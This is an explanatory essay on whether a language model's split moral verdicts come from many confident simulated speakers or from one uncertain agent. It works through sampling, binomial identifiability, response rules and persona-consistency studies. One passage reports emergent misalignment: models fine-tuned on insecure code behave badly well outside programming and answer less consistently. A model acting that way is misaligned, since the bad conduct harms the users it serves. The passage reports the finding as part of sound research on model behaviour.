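# Many confident speakers or one uncertain agent: what a language model's moral verdicts can show

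## The question, and why one dilemma's answer frequencies cannot settle it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them moral questions, such as whether to report a friend who cheated, whether to help a dying parent end their life, or which of two patients should get a kidney. Researchers ask such questions too, often dozens of times each, because a model does not always give the same answer to the same question. It may answer "permissible" in 70% of runs and "wrong" in the other 30%.

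The text that a model learns from comes from millions of people who disagree with each other. So the model may be imitating a different speaker on each run, every one of them sure of the answer, with approving speakers turning up 70% of the time. Or one agent may stand behind all the runs, an agent that is unsure, leans towards "permissible", and answers now one way and now the other. The difference matters to anyone who takes moral advice from a model. An unsure agent has doubts that it could explain and that a good argument might remove. A confident speaker picked by lot has none, and a user who hears "wrong" has no way of knowing that the next user will meet somebody else. (On one view the two descriptions do not really differ, but even that view needs an account of what each would lead us to observe.)

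Basic probability theory shows that asking a model about the same dilemma more often does not help determine whether its verdicts come from many confident speakers or one uncertain agent.

### How sampling produces a verdict frequency

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a program draws one token in a lottery weighted by those probabilities. The program adds the token to the text and starts over. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, write the formula as

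$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

where $x_k$ is the score of token $k$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user can often choose. A low temperature piles the probability onto the likeliest tokens and a high one spreads it out. At zero the program simply takes the top token every time. Some programs also cut off the tail: top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold.

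A fresh sample is one run of the model from the same prompt, with no memory of other runs. A verdict frequency is the share of fresh samples in which the model gives a certain answer, with model, prompt and settings fixed. If the answer is a single token, the frequency approaches the probability that the sampler gives that token as the number of samples grows. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) proves that averaging many sampled choices and reading the probability directly from the model give the same result in the long run, and that the direct reading is the more efficient estimate. If the model reasons at length before it answers, the probability of "permissible" is the sum of the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that end there. That sum is impractical to write out, but sampling still estimates it. In both cases each answer has one probability, and more samples only make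 the estimate of it more precise.

The split also depends on the sampling settings. If a one-token answer splits 70–30 at a temperature of 1, the same scores give about 84–16 at 0.5 and about 60–40 at 2. At zero, the model always gives the more likely answer. Keeling and Street point out that the model's confidence should not change because a user changed a setting. They suggest measuring at a temperature of 1 with no top-p cut, which reproduces the probabilities the network learned in training. The running example assumes those settings.

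### The same binomial under both accounts

On the many-speakers account, the spread of verdicts comes from a mixture of simulated speakers, each confident in one answer. A mixture is a probability distribution that arises in two steps: first draw a hidden type, then draw an answer from that type. Suppose that 70% of the speakers always answer "permissible" and 30% always answer "wrong". Then

$$P(\text{permissible}) = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7.$$

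On the one-agent account, the spread expresses a single agent's uncertainty or indecision. Suppose this agent has a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.7 that the act is permissible, and answers in proportion to it. Then the probability that it answers "permissible" is again 0.7.

Fresh samples share no memory, so under both accounts the answers are independent of each other and the probabilities multiply. Any particular run of $n$ answers with $k$ "permissible" among them has probability $0.7^k \times 0.3^{n-k}$, in whatever order they came. Counting the possible orders gives

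$$P(k \text{ of } n) = \binom{n}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{\,n-k},$$

the binomial distribution. Seven "permissible" answers in ten have a probability of 0.267 if a crowd produced them and 0.267 if a doubter did. Since this holds for every $k$ and every $n$, no result favours either account. A hundred samples measure the frequency with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points and ten thousand with one of 0.46, which is a real gain in precision about the wrong thing. A researcher who gave the two accounts even odds beforehand should still give them even odds after a million samples.

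A property is identifiable if different values of it would give different distributions of data, so that enough data could reveal it. Here the overall frequency is identifiable, but whether it comes from many confident speakers or one uncertain agent is not. The same problem arises if the speakers are not completely sure. If half of them answer "permissible" 90% of the time and the other half do so 50% of the time, the total is again 70%. Any mix of speakers whose average probability of answering "permissible" is 0.7 gives the same distribution of answers on one dilemma.

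### Why human surveys do not get stuck here

The proof depends on each fresh sample drawing a new speaker. With people, the researcher can go back to the same one.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did this for kidney dilemmas. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people chose between pairs of fictional patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that few people would notice. One contested pair split the answers 71.9% to 28.1%, close to the split in the running example. If each person had answered like a weighted coin with those odds, the average person would have given their own more frequent answer about 72 or 73% of the time, but the actual figure was 87.9%. Another pair split the group almost evenly, 52.9% to 47.1%. Weighted coins would have given their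 own more frequent answer around 60% of the time, and the participants did so 86.4% of the time. So most of the disagreement was between people, though each person also wavered somewhat. *how stable are moral judgments* (2022), a summary of research on sacrificial dilemmas (whether to harm one person to save several), reports a similar mix. People's ratings correlated at .66 from one occasion to the next, and on average 14% of judgments changed from accepting a claim to not accepting it, or the reverse.

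Toxicologists face the same problem with poisons. A dose that kills half of a group of animals may have killed the more sensitive half, or it may have given every animal an even chance of dying. *Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles after Repeated Topical Exposure to Insecticide* describes a long debate between these hypotheses, called "individual tolerance" and "stochastic death". Researchers can test them by giving the survivors a second dose. *A Method to Predict and Understand Fish Survival Under Dynamic Chemical Stress* gives the example of 100 fish, of which 50 die after the first dose. Once the survivors recover, an identical dose should kill 25 more if death is a matter of chance, and none if the survivors are the more tolerant fish.

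Economists face this problem whenever they pool choices. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) lists the two sources of random-looking choice: different people choosing differently, and the same person choosing differently when asked again. In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, Si (2026) shows that analysts who assume people do not differ from one another mistake those differences for difficulty in comparing the options. In two applications, differences between people explained the apparent violations of standard choice models well without any such difficulty.

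Once a fresh sample from a language model ends, a researcher cannot return to the speaker who gave it, if there was one. The researcher can ask a second question in the same conversation, but the model then reads its first answer as part of the text, and that alone may shape the second answer.

### An uncertain agent needs a response rule

The 70% in the one-agent account depends on the assumption that the agent answers in proportion to its credence. That is one response rule, meaning a rule that turns credences into answers, and other rules are at least as natural. Someone who is 70% sure that an act is permissible and must answer in one word may well say "permissible" every time, in which case a credence of 0.7 would produce a verdict frequency of 100%.

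Between these lies a whole family of rules. Let $c$ be the credence and let the chance of answering "permissible" be

$$\frac{c^{\beta}}{c^{\beta} + (1-c)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent sides with its favoured answer.

| Response rule | Frequency from a credence of 0.7 | Credence behind a frequency of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional ($\beta = 1$) | 70% | 0.70 |
| Sharper ($\beta = 2$) | 84% | 0.60 |
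| Sharper still ($\beta = 4$) | 97% | 0.55 |
| Always the favoured answer | 100% | none |

So even a researcher who knew there was one agent could not infer its credence from the frequency without knowing the rule. Keeling and Street reach much the same conclusion from philosophy. Even with good settings, they find no positive reason yet to think that the spread of a model's answers carries information about its credences. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives a reason to expect the two to differ. It distinguishes the chance that an answer is correct from the chance that a model should output it. A model that learned to give its best guess should give that guess nearly every time, however unsure it is.

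In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models in three domains: kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments. In each domain, they asked every model 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases. They then checked whether one hidden number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict all the answers. It predicted the strongest models' answers well, and those models came close to following a threshold rule, taking an action once the inferred belief passed a certain point. Weaker models followed the belief only noisily. None of the domains is moral, so the result may not carry over to moral questions. If it does, strong models don't answer in proportion to their beliefs, and the simplest version of the one-agent account fails for them.

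Foster (2026) adds to the doubt in *Do Language Models Mix?*, which tested whether six models could pick between two letters with stated probabilities, such as 1/4 for one of them. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, they gave the less likely letter in 52 of 14,400 replies, whereas following the instructions exactly would have produced about 2,500. People, by contrast, tend to match probabilities. An agent built on one of these models could therefore hardly follow a deliberate policy of answering in proportion to its credence unless it had an outside source of random numbers, with which all six models did well. It could still answer in that proportion without any policy if its token probabilities happened to match its credence.

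A single agent could also produce the split if its reasoning varied between runs. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the reported probabilities was associated with which reasoning text the model had written. An agent that always gives the answer it favours after deliberating would still answer "permissible" in 70% of runs if its deliberation favoured that answer in 70% of them. This is also a mixture, in which the hidden draw is a line of reasoning rather than a speaker, and the binomial formula is the same.

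This freedom weakens an account as well as defending it. Smolin and Wilder note that if any rule is allowed, a single number can encode any behaviour. A one-agent account that specifies no response rule predicts nothing, and neither does a many-speakers account that sets no limit on how unsure the speakers can be.

### Varying the stakes

It might seem that we could solve this problem with the same dilemma by changing only how many lives the act would save. Suppose the model answers "permissible" in 20% of fresh samples when the act saves one person, 45% when it saves two, and 70% when it saves five. This steady increase can look like the result of a single agent weighing harms against benefits.

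A crowd can produce the same three frequencies if each speaker has a fixed threshold, the smallest number of lives that would justify the act. If 20% of speakers need only one life, 25% need two, 25% need three to five, and 30% need more than five, the crowd matches the frequencies exactly, even though no speaker is uncertain.

A single agent with one threshold can produce the same curve as the crowd if its impression of the stakes varies randomly from sample to sample. It answers "permissible" when the number of lives $x$ plus a random error $\varepsilon$ reaches its threshold $t$. The condition $x + \varepsilon \geq t$ is the same as $t - \varepsilon \leq x$, so the agent behaves as though it drew a new threshold, $t - \varepsilon$, each time. If $t - \varepsilon$ has the same distribution as the crowd's thresholds, the two curves agree at every level of the stakes. A suitable error distribution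 exists for any rising curve, so testing more levels gives the researcher a more detailed curve that both accounts still fit.

Human answers to such cases suggest the crowd reading. *Sidetracked by trolleys* observes that most people would probably accept pushing a man off a footbridge to save a thousand lives, while fewer accept it to save five, and attributes this to different views of how much harm one must prevent to justify breaking the rule. *Switching Away from Utilitarianism* reports that only 22% of participants thought it acceptable to switch a runaway trolley from a track with one person on it to another track that also had one person on it. But each participant in that study judged a single case, so the 22% could in principle reflect a firm minority or general hesitation. The crowd reading is reasonable for people because of the evidence from asking them again. For a model, the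 curves can differ only once the same sample answers more than one question.

### Agreement with human surveys

Suppose instead that 70% of people in a good survey call the act permissible, and the model does too in 70% of samples. This match does not settle whether the model has reproduced the population, though it may seem to.

A model whose answer frequencies match a survey may be simulating the public. But a single agent that knows how opinion divides could also reasonably base its confidence on that division. If seven in ten thoughtful people think an act permissible and the agent has nothing else to go on, 0.7 is a sensible credence. Developers already train single models to do this. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) describes a model that learns to give the majority's label with a confidence score that reflects how far human annotators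 disagreed. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) formally defines a task in which one model must predict the share of annotators who choose a label. Frequencies that match the survey could therefore come from a faithful simulation of the public or from a well-informed but uncertain agent that gives each answer in proportion to its credence.

Models' answer frequencies often match people's poorly. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gave models 14 kidney-allocation choices that people had already faced, and ran the set 60 times per model. People went against the majority choice in 17.3% of their answers. In the eight models compared, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the corresponding share ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. This counts against the idea that those models sampled from the general public. It does not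 count against the many-speakers account, which does not require the speakers to be representative. A model might nearly always draw from a narrow set of like-minded characters.

### Wording, order and indifference

A 70–30 split may also come from how the question is asked, or from an agent that is indifferent to which answer it gives. In either case, the split would not reflect moral opinion, whether one agent's or many speakers'.

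In one version of a two-player game in Foster's experiments, the payoffs gave the model no reason to prefer either move. Averaged over all versions of the prompt, the models that reasoned chose each move close to half the time. Google's Gemma 4 picked whichever move came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies, and its choices split evenly because Foster had listed each move first in half of the prompts. The model was indifferent and had a habit of taking the first option, so the even split was not a sign of randomness or doubt. Someone who thinks two acts are equally good may be quite certain of that, so indifference is different from a credence of 0.5, though the two are easy to confuse.

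Moral verdicts show the same sensitivity. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models altered versions of 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, no more than expected from the models' ordinary variation between runs. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. The format of the request mattered more. Two structured formats, one asking for the verdict first and the other for the explanation first, produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time.

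Holding the prompt fixed, as the definition of a verdict frequency requires, prevents the artefact in Foster's pooled figures, but morally irrelevant details of the prompt can still affect the frequency. If the model answers "permissible" 70% of the time when that option is listed first and 40% when it is listed second, the 70% partly reflects list order. There is little for either account to explain until someone has swapped the options and compared the results.

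### What the early study measured, and what later work has added

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) made an early large-scale measurement of verdict frequencies. They wrote and generated 687 scenarios with a clearly better option, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones with no clearly better option, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother who asks to die. They gave each scenario to 28 models in six question forms, using three templates with the two actions in either order. For each form, they drew ten samples on the ambiguous scenarios and five on the clear ones. They set the temperature to 1 and started every question from an empty context, so each answer was a fresh sample.

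From the frequencies they computed an entropy,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

which, with logarithms to base 2, is 0 when all the answers agree, 0.88 for a 70–30 split and 1 for an even one. They call this quantity the model's uncertainty. On the ambiguous scenarios most models had a high entropy. Seven, including GPT-4 and an early Claude, had a clear preference in most cases, with an average entropy of 0.7, or roughly an 80–20 split. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences put it there. That would fit an agent that training had made more decided, and it would fit a crowd from which training had removed most of the dissenters.

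Calling the entropy "uncertainty" is an interpretation that the entropy alone cannot support, because it is calculated from the answer frequencies, which would be the same for many confident speakers as for one uncertain agent. The study explicitly treats models as "survey respondents" and sets aside research that treats them as simulators of people. It also measures the spread of answers within each question form separately from the disagreement between forms. If three of the six forms give 100% "permissible" and the other three give 40%, the pooled frequency is 70% and its entropy is 0.88, but the average entropy within a form is only 0.49. The remainder comes entirely from the change of wording. These measures isolate the effect of wording, but either account could still explain the spread within a form. When a model gave no valid answer to a scenario in some form, the researchers entered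 0.5, which slightly distorts the numbers by counting a failure to answer as an even split.

Later studies, with newer models and tighter controls, mostly find less spread than in the running example. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew 15 samples on each of 200 dilemmas at a temperature of 0.4 and measured entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.04 for GPT-4.1 and 0.16 for DeepSeek V3, the most variable of their four models. A change of presentation was more likely to flip a model's verdict on dilemmas where its answers varied more between runs. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put healthcare cases to 19 model configurations ten times each, and the median share of the most common answer was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), 40% of the repeated combinations of dilemma and question form gave identical answers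 every time, even at a temperature of 1. Whether we interpret a model as many confident speakers or one uncertain agent, we have to explain why its answers so often agree.

Some researchers still interpret the spread of a model's answers as one agent's state of mind. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) records a model's distribution of answers on a seven-point scale, shows the model a persuasive argument, and interprets any change in the distribution as a shift in the model's stance and uncertainty, even when its most common answer stays the same. But the distribution would change in the same way if the argument had altered which speakers the model was likely to imitate.

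## The case for many confident speakers

How often a model gives each verdict is equally consistent with many confident speakers and one uncertain agent, so the case for many speakers has to rest on how a language model learns. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents by many people. On the many-speakers account, it therefore learns to imitate people rather than to hold opinions, and each moral verdict it produces belongs to whichever person it is imitating.

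### In the words of its defenders

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can infer from a text what kind of person probably wrote it, including what that person believes and wants, and then continue as that person would. The model as a whole has no such beliefs. Its training text comes from people who contradict each other, so "these beliefs exist only for individual agents being modeled in context". On this view, nothing inside the model in the running example is 70% sure that the act is permissible.

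*Simulators* (janus, 2022), an influential online essay, distinguishes the simulator, the trained network, from the simulacra, the characters that appear when the network runs. The network relates to its characters roughly as the laws of physics relate to everything that obeys them. The same laws govern people with opposite aims, as well as rocks, and have no aims of their own. The essay also compares the network to an agnostic politician with "no psychic unity within him", who can argue for hardline beliefs and then just as easily for the opposing side.

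In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds compare a chatbot to an improvising actor who works out who the character is while playing it. At any point in a conversation, many characters fit what has been said so far. They call this range of characters, with a probability for each, a superposition of simulacra. Unlike an actor, a chatbot has nobody with views of their own behind the part, because "it is role-play all the way down". They take no position on whether the network contains anything that corresponds to a separate character. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) restates the superposition idea, describing a model as maintaining a distribution over possible characters that shifts as the conversation unfolds.

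### From many authors to a single prediction

The argument from pretraining begins with the penalty that training tries to reduce. For each token, the penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Suppose a passage continues with "permissible" in 70% of the documents where it appears and with "wrong" in the other 30%. With natural logarithms, the average penalty is 0.61 if the network gives "permissible" a probability of 0.7, 0.69 at 0.5, and 1.39 at 0.99. The penalty is lowest when the probability equals the frequency, so a well-trained network reproduces the split instead of always giving the more common answer.

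The split exists because different people wrote the documents. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, a doctoral dissertation, writes the ideal prediction as a mixture over hidden authors. For a finite number of speaker types it is

$$P(a \mid c) = \sum_s P(s \mid c)\,P(a \mid s, c),$$

where $c$ is the context (all the text so far), $a$ is the next answer and $s$ is a possible speaker. The weight of each speaker follows from Bayes' rule:

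$$P(s \mid c) \propto P(s)\,P(c \mid s).$$

A speaker gets more weight if speakers of that kind are common in the training text, and also if they would write or reply to something like the context.

Suppose that 40% of the relevant authors judge acts by their results and would call this act permissible, while 60% follow strict rules and would call it wrong, and that a context like this prompt is 3.5 times as likely to occur with an author who judges by results. The two groups then have weights of $0.4 \times 3.5 = 1.4$ and $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. Dividing each weight by their sum gives 0.7 and 0.3. Since both types of author are sure of their answers, the predicted probability of "permissible" is 0.7.

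Most of the authors in this example would answer "wrong", but most of the model's samples are "permissible" because the wording of the prompt has changed how much weight each author gets.

A network could predict the answer to the first dilemma from memorised frequencies, with no notion of an author. Tracking authors helps because a document usually has only one. If the text goes on to a second dilemma that divides the two types in the same way, a network that used only the overall frequency would again incur an average penalty of 0.61, while one that used the first answer to identify the author's type would incur none. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Because they persist, inferring them makes the speaker's text easier to predict.

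Andreas tested this on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed a different set, and the remaining third believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article listed ten propositions that its single author believed. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without information about who wrote them. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with the first set of beliefs, 33% with the second, and 36% only with an author who believed both. The articles contradicted each other, but most were individually coherent. A simple linear formula could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. Setting the initial state to the average for the first type of author made the network produce that type's propositions 89% of the time.

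Andreas describes a similar case with real text, an earlier experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it any star ratings. A single neuron came to indicate whether the reviewer was pleased, with 92% accuracy on film reviews, and the researchers could make the network generate favourable or hostile reviews by fixing that neuron's value. Reviewers disagree about products much as people disagree about dilemmas, so this is fairly good evidence that prediction alone can teach a network to track a writer's attitude.

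The formula by itself is much weaker evidence. One can write any set of probabilities as a weighted sum over hidden types, so a model that fits the formula does not have to contain anything like a speaker. Kang claims only that models' internal states behave as if they tracked who is speaking, not that models explicitly compute the weights.

The argument also doesn't show that the speakers are confident. The sum can include an author with doubts, whose $P(a \mid s, c)$ might be 0.6. Every author in Andreas's encyclopedia was sure because Andreas made them that way. The best general reason to expect confidence is that people are fairly decided. In the kidney experiments of Boerstler and colleagues, participants repeated their own usual answer far more often than they would have if weighted coins had determined their answers. A faithful imitation of such people would waver only a little, but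 researchers have to measure whether models imitate them that faithfully.

### Drawn at the start, or narrowed along the way

The formula fits two accounts of what happens within one fresh sample. On the drawn-speaker reading, one speaker is drawn at random before the first answer and gives all the answers in that sample.

On the narrowing reading, the network carries the whole set of weights forward instead of picking one speaker at the start. It draws the first answer from the blend, and that answer becomes part of the context and changes the weights. Suppose one type of speaker says "permissible" 90% of the time and another says it 20% of the time. Starting weights of 0.71 and 0.29 give the familiar 70%. If the first answer is "permissible", the weight on the more approving type rises to 0.92, and after a second "permissible" on a dilemma that divides the types in the same way, it reaches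 0.98. If the first answer is "wrong", the weight falls to 0.24. If the two types were completely sure and disagreed, a single answer would put all the weight on one of them.

The account's defenders mostly describe the narrowing reading. Andreas writes that a language model "does not begin with a commitment to any specific set of beliefs", and that each token the sampler draws adds information about the speaker. Shanahan and colleagues also say that a chatbot doesn't settle on one role in advance, and compare it to a player of twenty questions who never picks an object.

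On the drawn-speaker reading, a user who gets the verdict "wrong" was already talking to a dissenter before asking the question. On the narrowing reading, dissenters came to dominate only after the sampler happened to draw "wrong", so the reasons that follow are the ones dissenters would give. A model that writes out its reasoning first might do most of its narrowing there, with almost all the weight on one kind of speaker by the time it reaches a verdict.

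### How sure are simulated speakers?

To measure a speaker's confidence, researchers need repeated answers from the same speaker. They get them by describing a persona in the prompt, such as a retired teacher or a young farmer, and asking the same question many times with that persona.

They can then split the variance of the answers into a part between personas and a part within them. The intraclass correlation is the share that lies between:

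$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in answers that lies between speakers, with "permissible" counted as 1 and "wrong" as 0. If 70% of speakers always say "permissible" and 30% never do, the variance is 0.21 between speakers and zero within them, so the ICC is 1. If half of the speakers say "permissible" 90% of the time and half say it 50% of the time, the overall frequency is still 70%, but the variance is 0.04 between speakers and 0.17 within them, so the ICC is 0.19. If every speaker has the same 70% chance of saying "permissible" on each answer, the ICC is zero. The ICC can therefore distinguish cases that have the same overall frequency, provided that the researcher knows which answers came from the same speaker.

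The most direct data on moral questions come from *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025). The study gave 15 models 100 personas and the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people to rate moral statements and considerations from 0 to 5. Every model answered each item ten times under each persona, one item per conversation. The table gives the average standard deviation between personas and within them for five of the models. The last column squares these averages to estimate the ICC. The estimate is rough and probably too high, because squaring the average standard deviation understates the within-persona variance when some personas' answers vary much more than others'.

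| Model | Spread between personas | Spread within a persona | Approximate ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.01 | above 0.99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Grok 4 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.84 |

These speakers may look more confident than they are, because Costa and his co-authors sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which hides hesitation. If a persona's next-token probabilities at a temperature of 1 were 70% for a rating of 3 and 30% for a rating of 4, it would give the 3 in 99.98% of samples at 0.1. Even a 55–45 split would become 88–12. When they raised the temperature for five OpenAI models, each persona's answers became much less consistent, while the differences between personas changed only moderately. The table is therefore good evidence that different personas lean towards different answers,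 but poor evidence of how strongly they do.

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) compared simulated speakers with real ones. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini profiles of 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey and asked the models the same 15 attitude questions the participants had answered. The profile accounted for 70% of the variance in Gemini's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's, but only 19% in the people's. People with the same profile often disagree, while the models stayed close to the answer typical of that profile. Asking again under the same persona added little variation. The variance between runs equaled 12% of the variance that profiles leave unexplained in people, or very roughly 10 to 15% of the variance in a model's own answers.

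This supports the idea that a simulated speaker is steady, but it does not show that a simulated speaker is surer than a real one. The human figure is low both because similar people disagree with each other and because each person wavers. The questions were also about attitudes, such as trust and immigration, rather than dilemmas.

Personas are less consistent in free writing. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight models introduced themselves three times under each of 1,144 personas, at the default sampling settings. The ICC, the share of variation that lies between personas, ranged from 0.17 to 0.51 when averaged over seven features of the language. For the lowest-scoring model, MiniMax-M2-Her, 83% of the variation was between introductions by the same persona. Most people also choose different words each time they introduce themselves, so this shows that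 a persona fixes style only loosely. It doesn't show uncertainty about moral verdicts, because a speaker who is sure that an act is wrong can still say so in different ways.

A high ICC can also mislead. JEV, a model released in September 2026, generates no text and returns a probability for every answer option. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) sent it the same questions about cultural values 30 times each and found an ICC of 0.997 for the average answer. JEV was returning the same undecided distribution every time, with a mean confidence of only 0.49 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the form of the request. An ICC shows that speakers are firm only if the researcher computes it from individual sampled answers, at a temperature that leaves their hesitation visible.

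Strong answers can also be inconsistent. Costa and Vicente (2026) found this in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* when they fine-tuned four models on insecure computer code. Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised set of examples, and training on insecure code tends to produce bad behaviour well outside programming. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave ratings of 0 or 5 in 73% of its answers under assigned personas, up from 19%, but its answers under the same persona contradicted each other more. In 109 of 3,000 combinations of persona and item, the highest and lowest ratings were at least four points apart, which had never happened before the fine-tuning. One answer from each persona would have shown the extreme ratings but not the inconsistency.

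### Speakers nobody asked for

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the speaker. In terms of the formula, the prompt puts nearly all of the weight $P(s \mid c)$ on one persona, and the experiment then estimates $P(a \mid s, c)$, how that persona answers. The 70–30 split arises when the prompt doesn't describe a speaker, and the many-speakers account attributes it to weight spread across several personas. Experiments with assigned personas don't measure that spread. A single uncertain agent could also play a stern judge consistently if asked.

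Asseri and Asseri provide a small test of whether a model's answers without a persona are a weighted average of its answers with assigned personas. If they were, they should lie among the personas' answers. On a scale of six cultural dimensions, JEV's English answers without a persona were 61.5 points from the centre of its American personas and 111 from the centre of its Saudi ones. The two centres were 100 points apart, and nearly all of the distance from the American centre was at right angles to the line between them. A blend of typical Americans and typical Saudis therefore could not have produced the default answers, though a blend that included other speakers still could. JEV is an unusual model, but the result is a reason not to treat assigned personas as a sample of the speakers a model would produce unasked.

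Kang comes closer to studying uninvited speakers, because the prompt asks for a self but lets the model choose which one. Given an open prompt such as "Tell me about yourself", a model that has only been pretrained writes a particular person's life story, and the stories describe a variety of people. Kang collected many of these stories, matched them to the demographic make-up of real survey samples, and had the models answer questions from three large Pew surveys as a continuation of each story. The answers were closer to the real distributions of opinion than answers under ordinary persona prompts, and more consistent with each other.

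### Does later training leave a crowd?

Hardly anyone takes moral advice from a base model, which has only been through pretraining. Chatbots also go through post-training, in which developers train the model on examples of good assistant behaviour and then train it to produce responses that human or automated judges score highly. Kang argues that this moves probability towards a narrow set of approved responses, so that the remaining speakers are all helpful and safe assistants. Across seven model families and five collections of conversations, base models matched human speech better than their post-trained versions did and kept more of its variety. If post-training had removed most of the speakers, we would expect low verdict entropies like those that van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured.

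Assigned personas also tend to answer alike, which Xiao and colleagues call persona collapse. They gave each persona 26 attributes, including age, politics and occupation, and had it rate 131 ethical scenarios on a five-point scale. A persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's moral ratings. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, effectively used only 1.2 of the five ratings, and on 17 scenarios all 1,144 personas gave the same rating. Suchecki and Florès found that their simulated respondents' answers varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for real people. If speakers differ so little even when a prompt describes them in detail, strong moral disagreement seems unlikely between speakers that no prompt describes.

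The collapse did not appear on every measure. Xiao and her co-authors report that further training on fictional characters narrowed the population. For one Llama model, this training lowered the effective number of options from 3.4 to 1.4 on a personality questionnaire, but raised it from 3.0 to 4.3 on the moral scenarios. The wider range might come from more distinct characters or from noisier answers. The ICC could help to tell these apart, but they calculated it only for the self-introductions. They also had no human ratings of the scenarios, so it is unknown how much of the variation in people's ratings political ideology would have explained. All their models had already been through post-training, so it is also unclear how much of the blurring began there.

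Costa and Vicente provide clearer evidence that later training can damage a model's repertoire of speakers. Fine-tuning on insecure code cut the steadiness of answers within a persona by 75% on average across their four models. Fine-tuning on harmless code cut it by 60%, so much of the loss did not come from harmful content. In one of the models, Qwen3-235B, the activations from different persona prompts varied along fewer directions after fine-tuning on insecure code than before fine-tuning or after fine-tuning on harmless code.

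Defenders of the account can partly answer this. Shanahan and colleagues made their case for base models, where the evidence of variety is strongest. For chatbots, Costa and colleagues found that the spread between assigned personas differed by a factor of only 1.6 across the 15 models, with no clear pattern by developer. Steadiness within a persona differed by a factor of 33, and model family accounted for nearly all of that difference. They conclude that pretraining mainly determines how much a model's answers can differ between personas, while post-training mainly determines how steadily it plays each one. If so, post-training leaves much of this range available, at least to users who ask for it. The argument also needs only two speakers, since two kinds of assistant that disagree about one dilemma can produce a 70–30 split on it even if they agree about nearly everything else.

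That last point protects the account but also weakens it. A crowd of almost identical assistants looks much like one assistant who wavers on a few hard questions, and calling them separate speakers is useful only if each has settled views that also show up in other answers. Minder and colleagues describe a widespread view, one version of which is called the persona selection model, that post-training assembles the assistant as a single character from fragments of many speakers' personas. Such a character could have inherited those speakers' disagreements and be uncertain itself.

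## The case for one uncertain agent, and the test of hedging

On the strongest version of the one-agent account, every verdict a chatbot gives belongs to the single character that post-training selects or builds. If the chatbot answers "permissible" in 70% of fresh samples, that character is unsure.

The account therefore needs evidence that a single character gives all the verdicts and that this character has doubts. Research on how post-training shapes chatbots is mainly relevant to whether there is a single character. To look for doubts, we can borrow a thought experiment from moral philosophy and offer the model an option that suits only someone who is unsure.

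### How training could select one character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop the view that a chatbot mainly plays one character. They published it through Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They distinguish this character, the Assistant, from the network that writes its lines, as we distinguish a novel's character from its author. They are wary of attributing beliefs or values to the network but think it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant. So someone who denies that a neural network can have moral doubts can still accept the one-agent account by attributing the doubts to the character.

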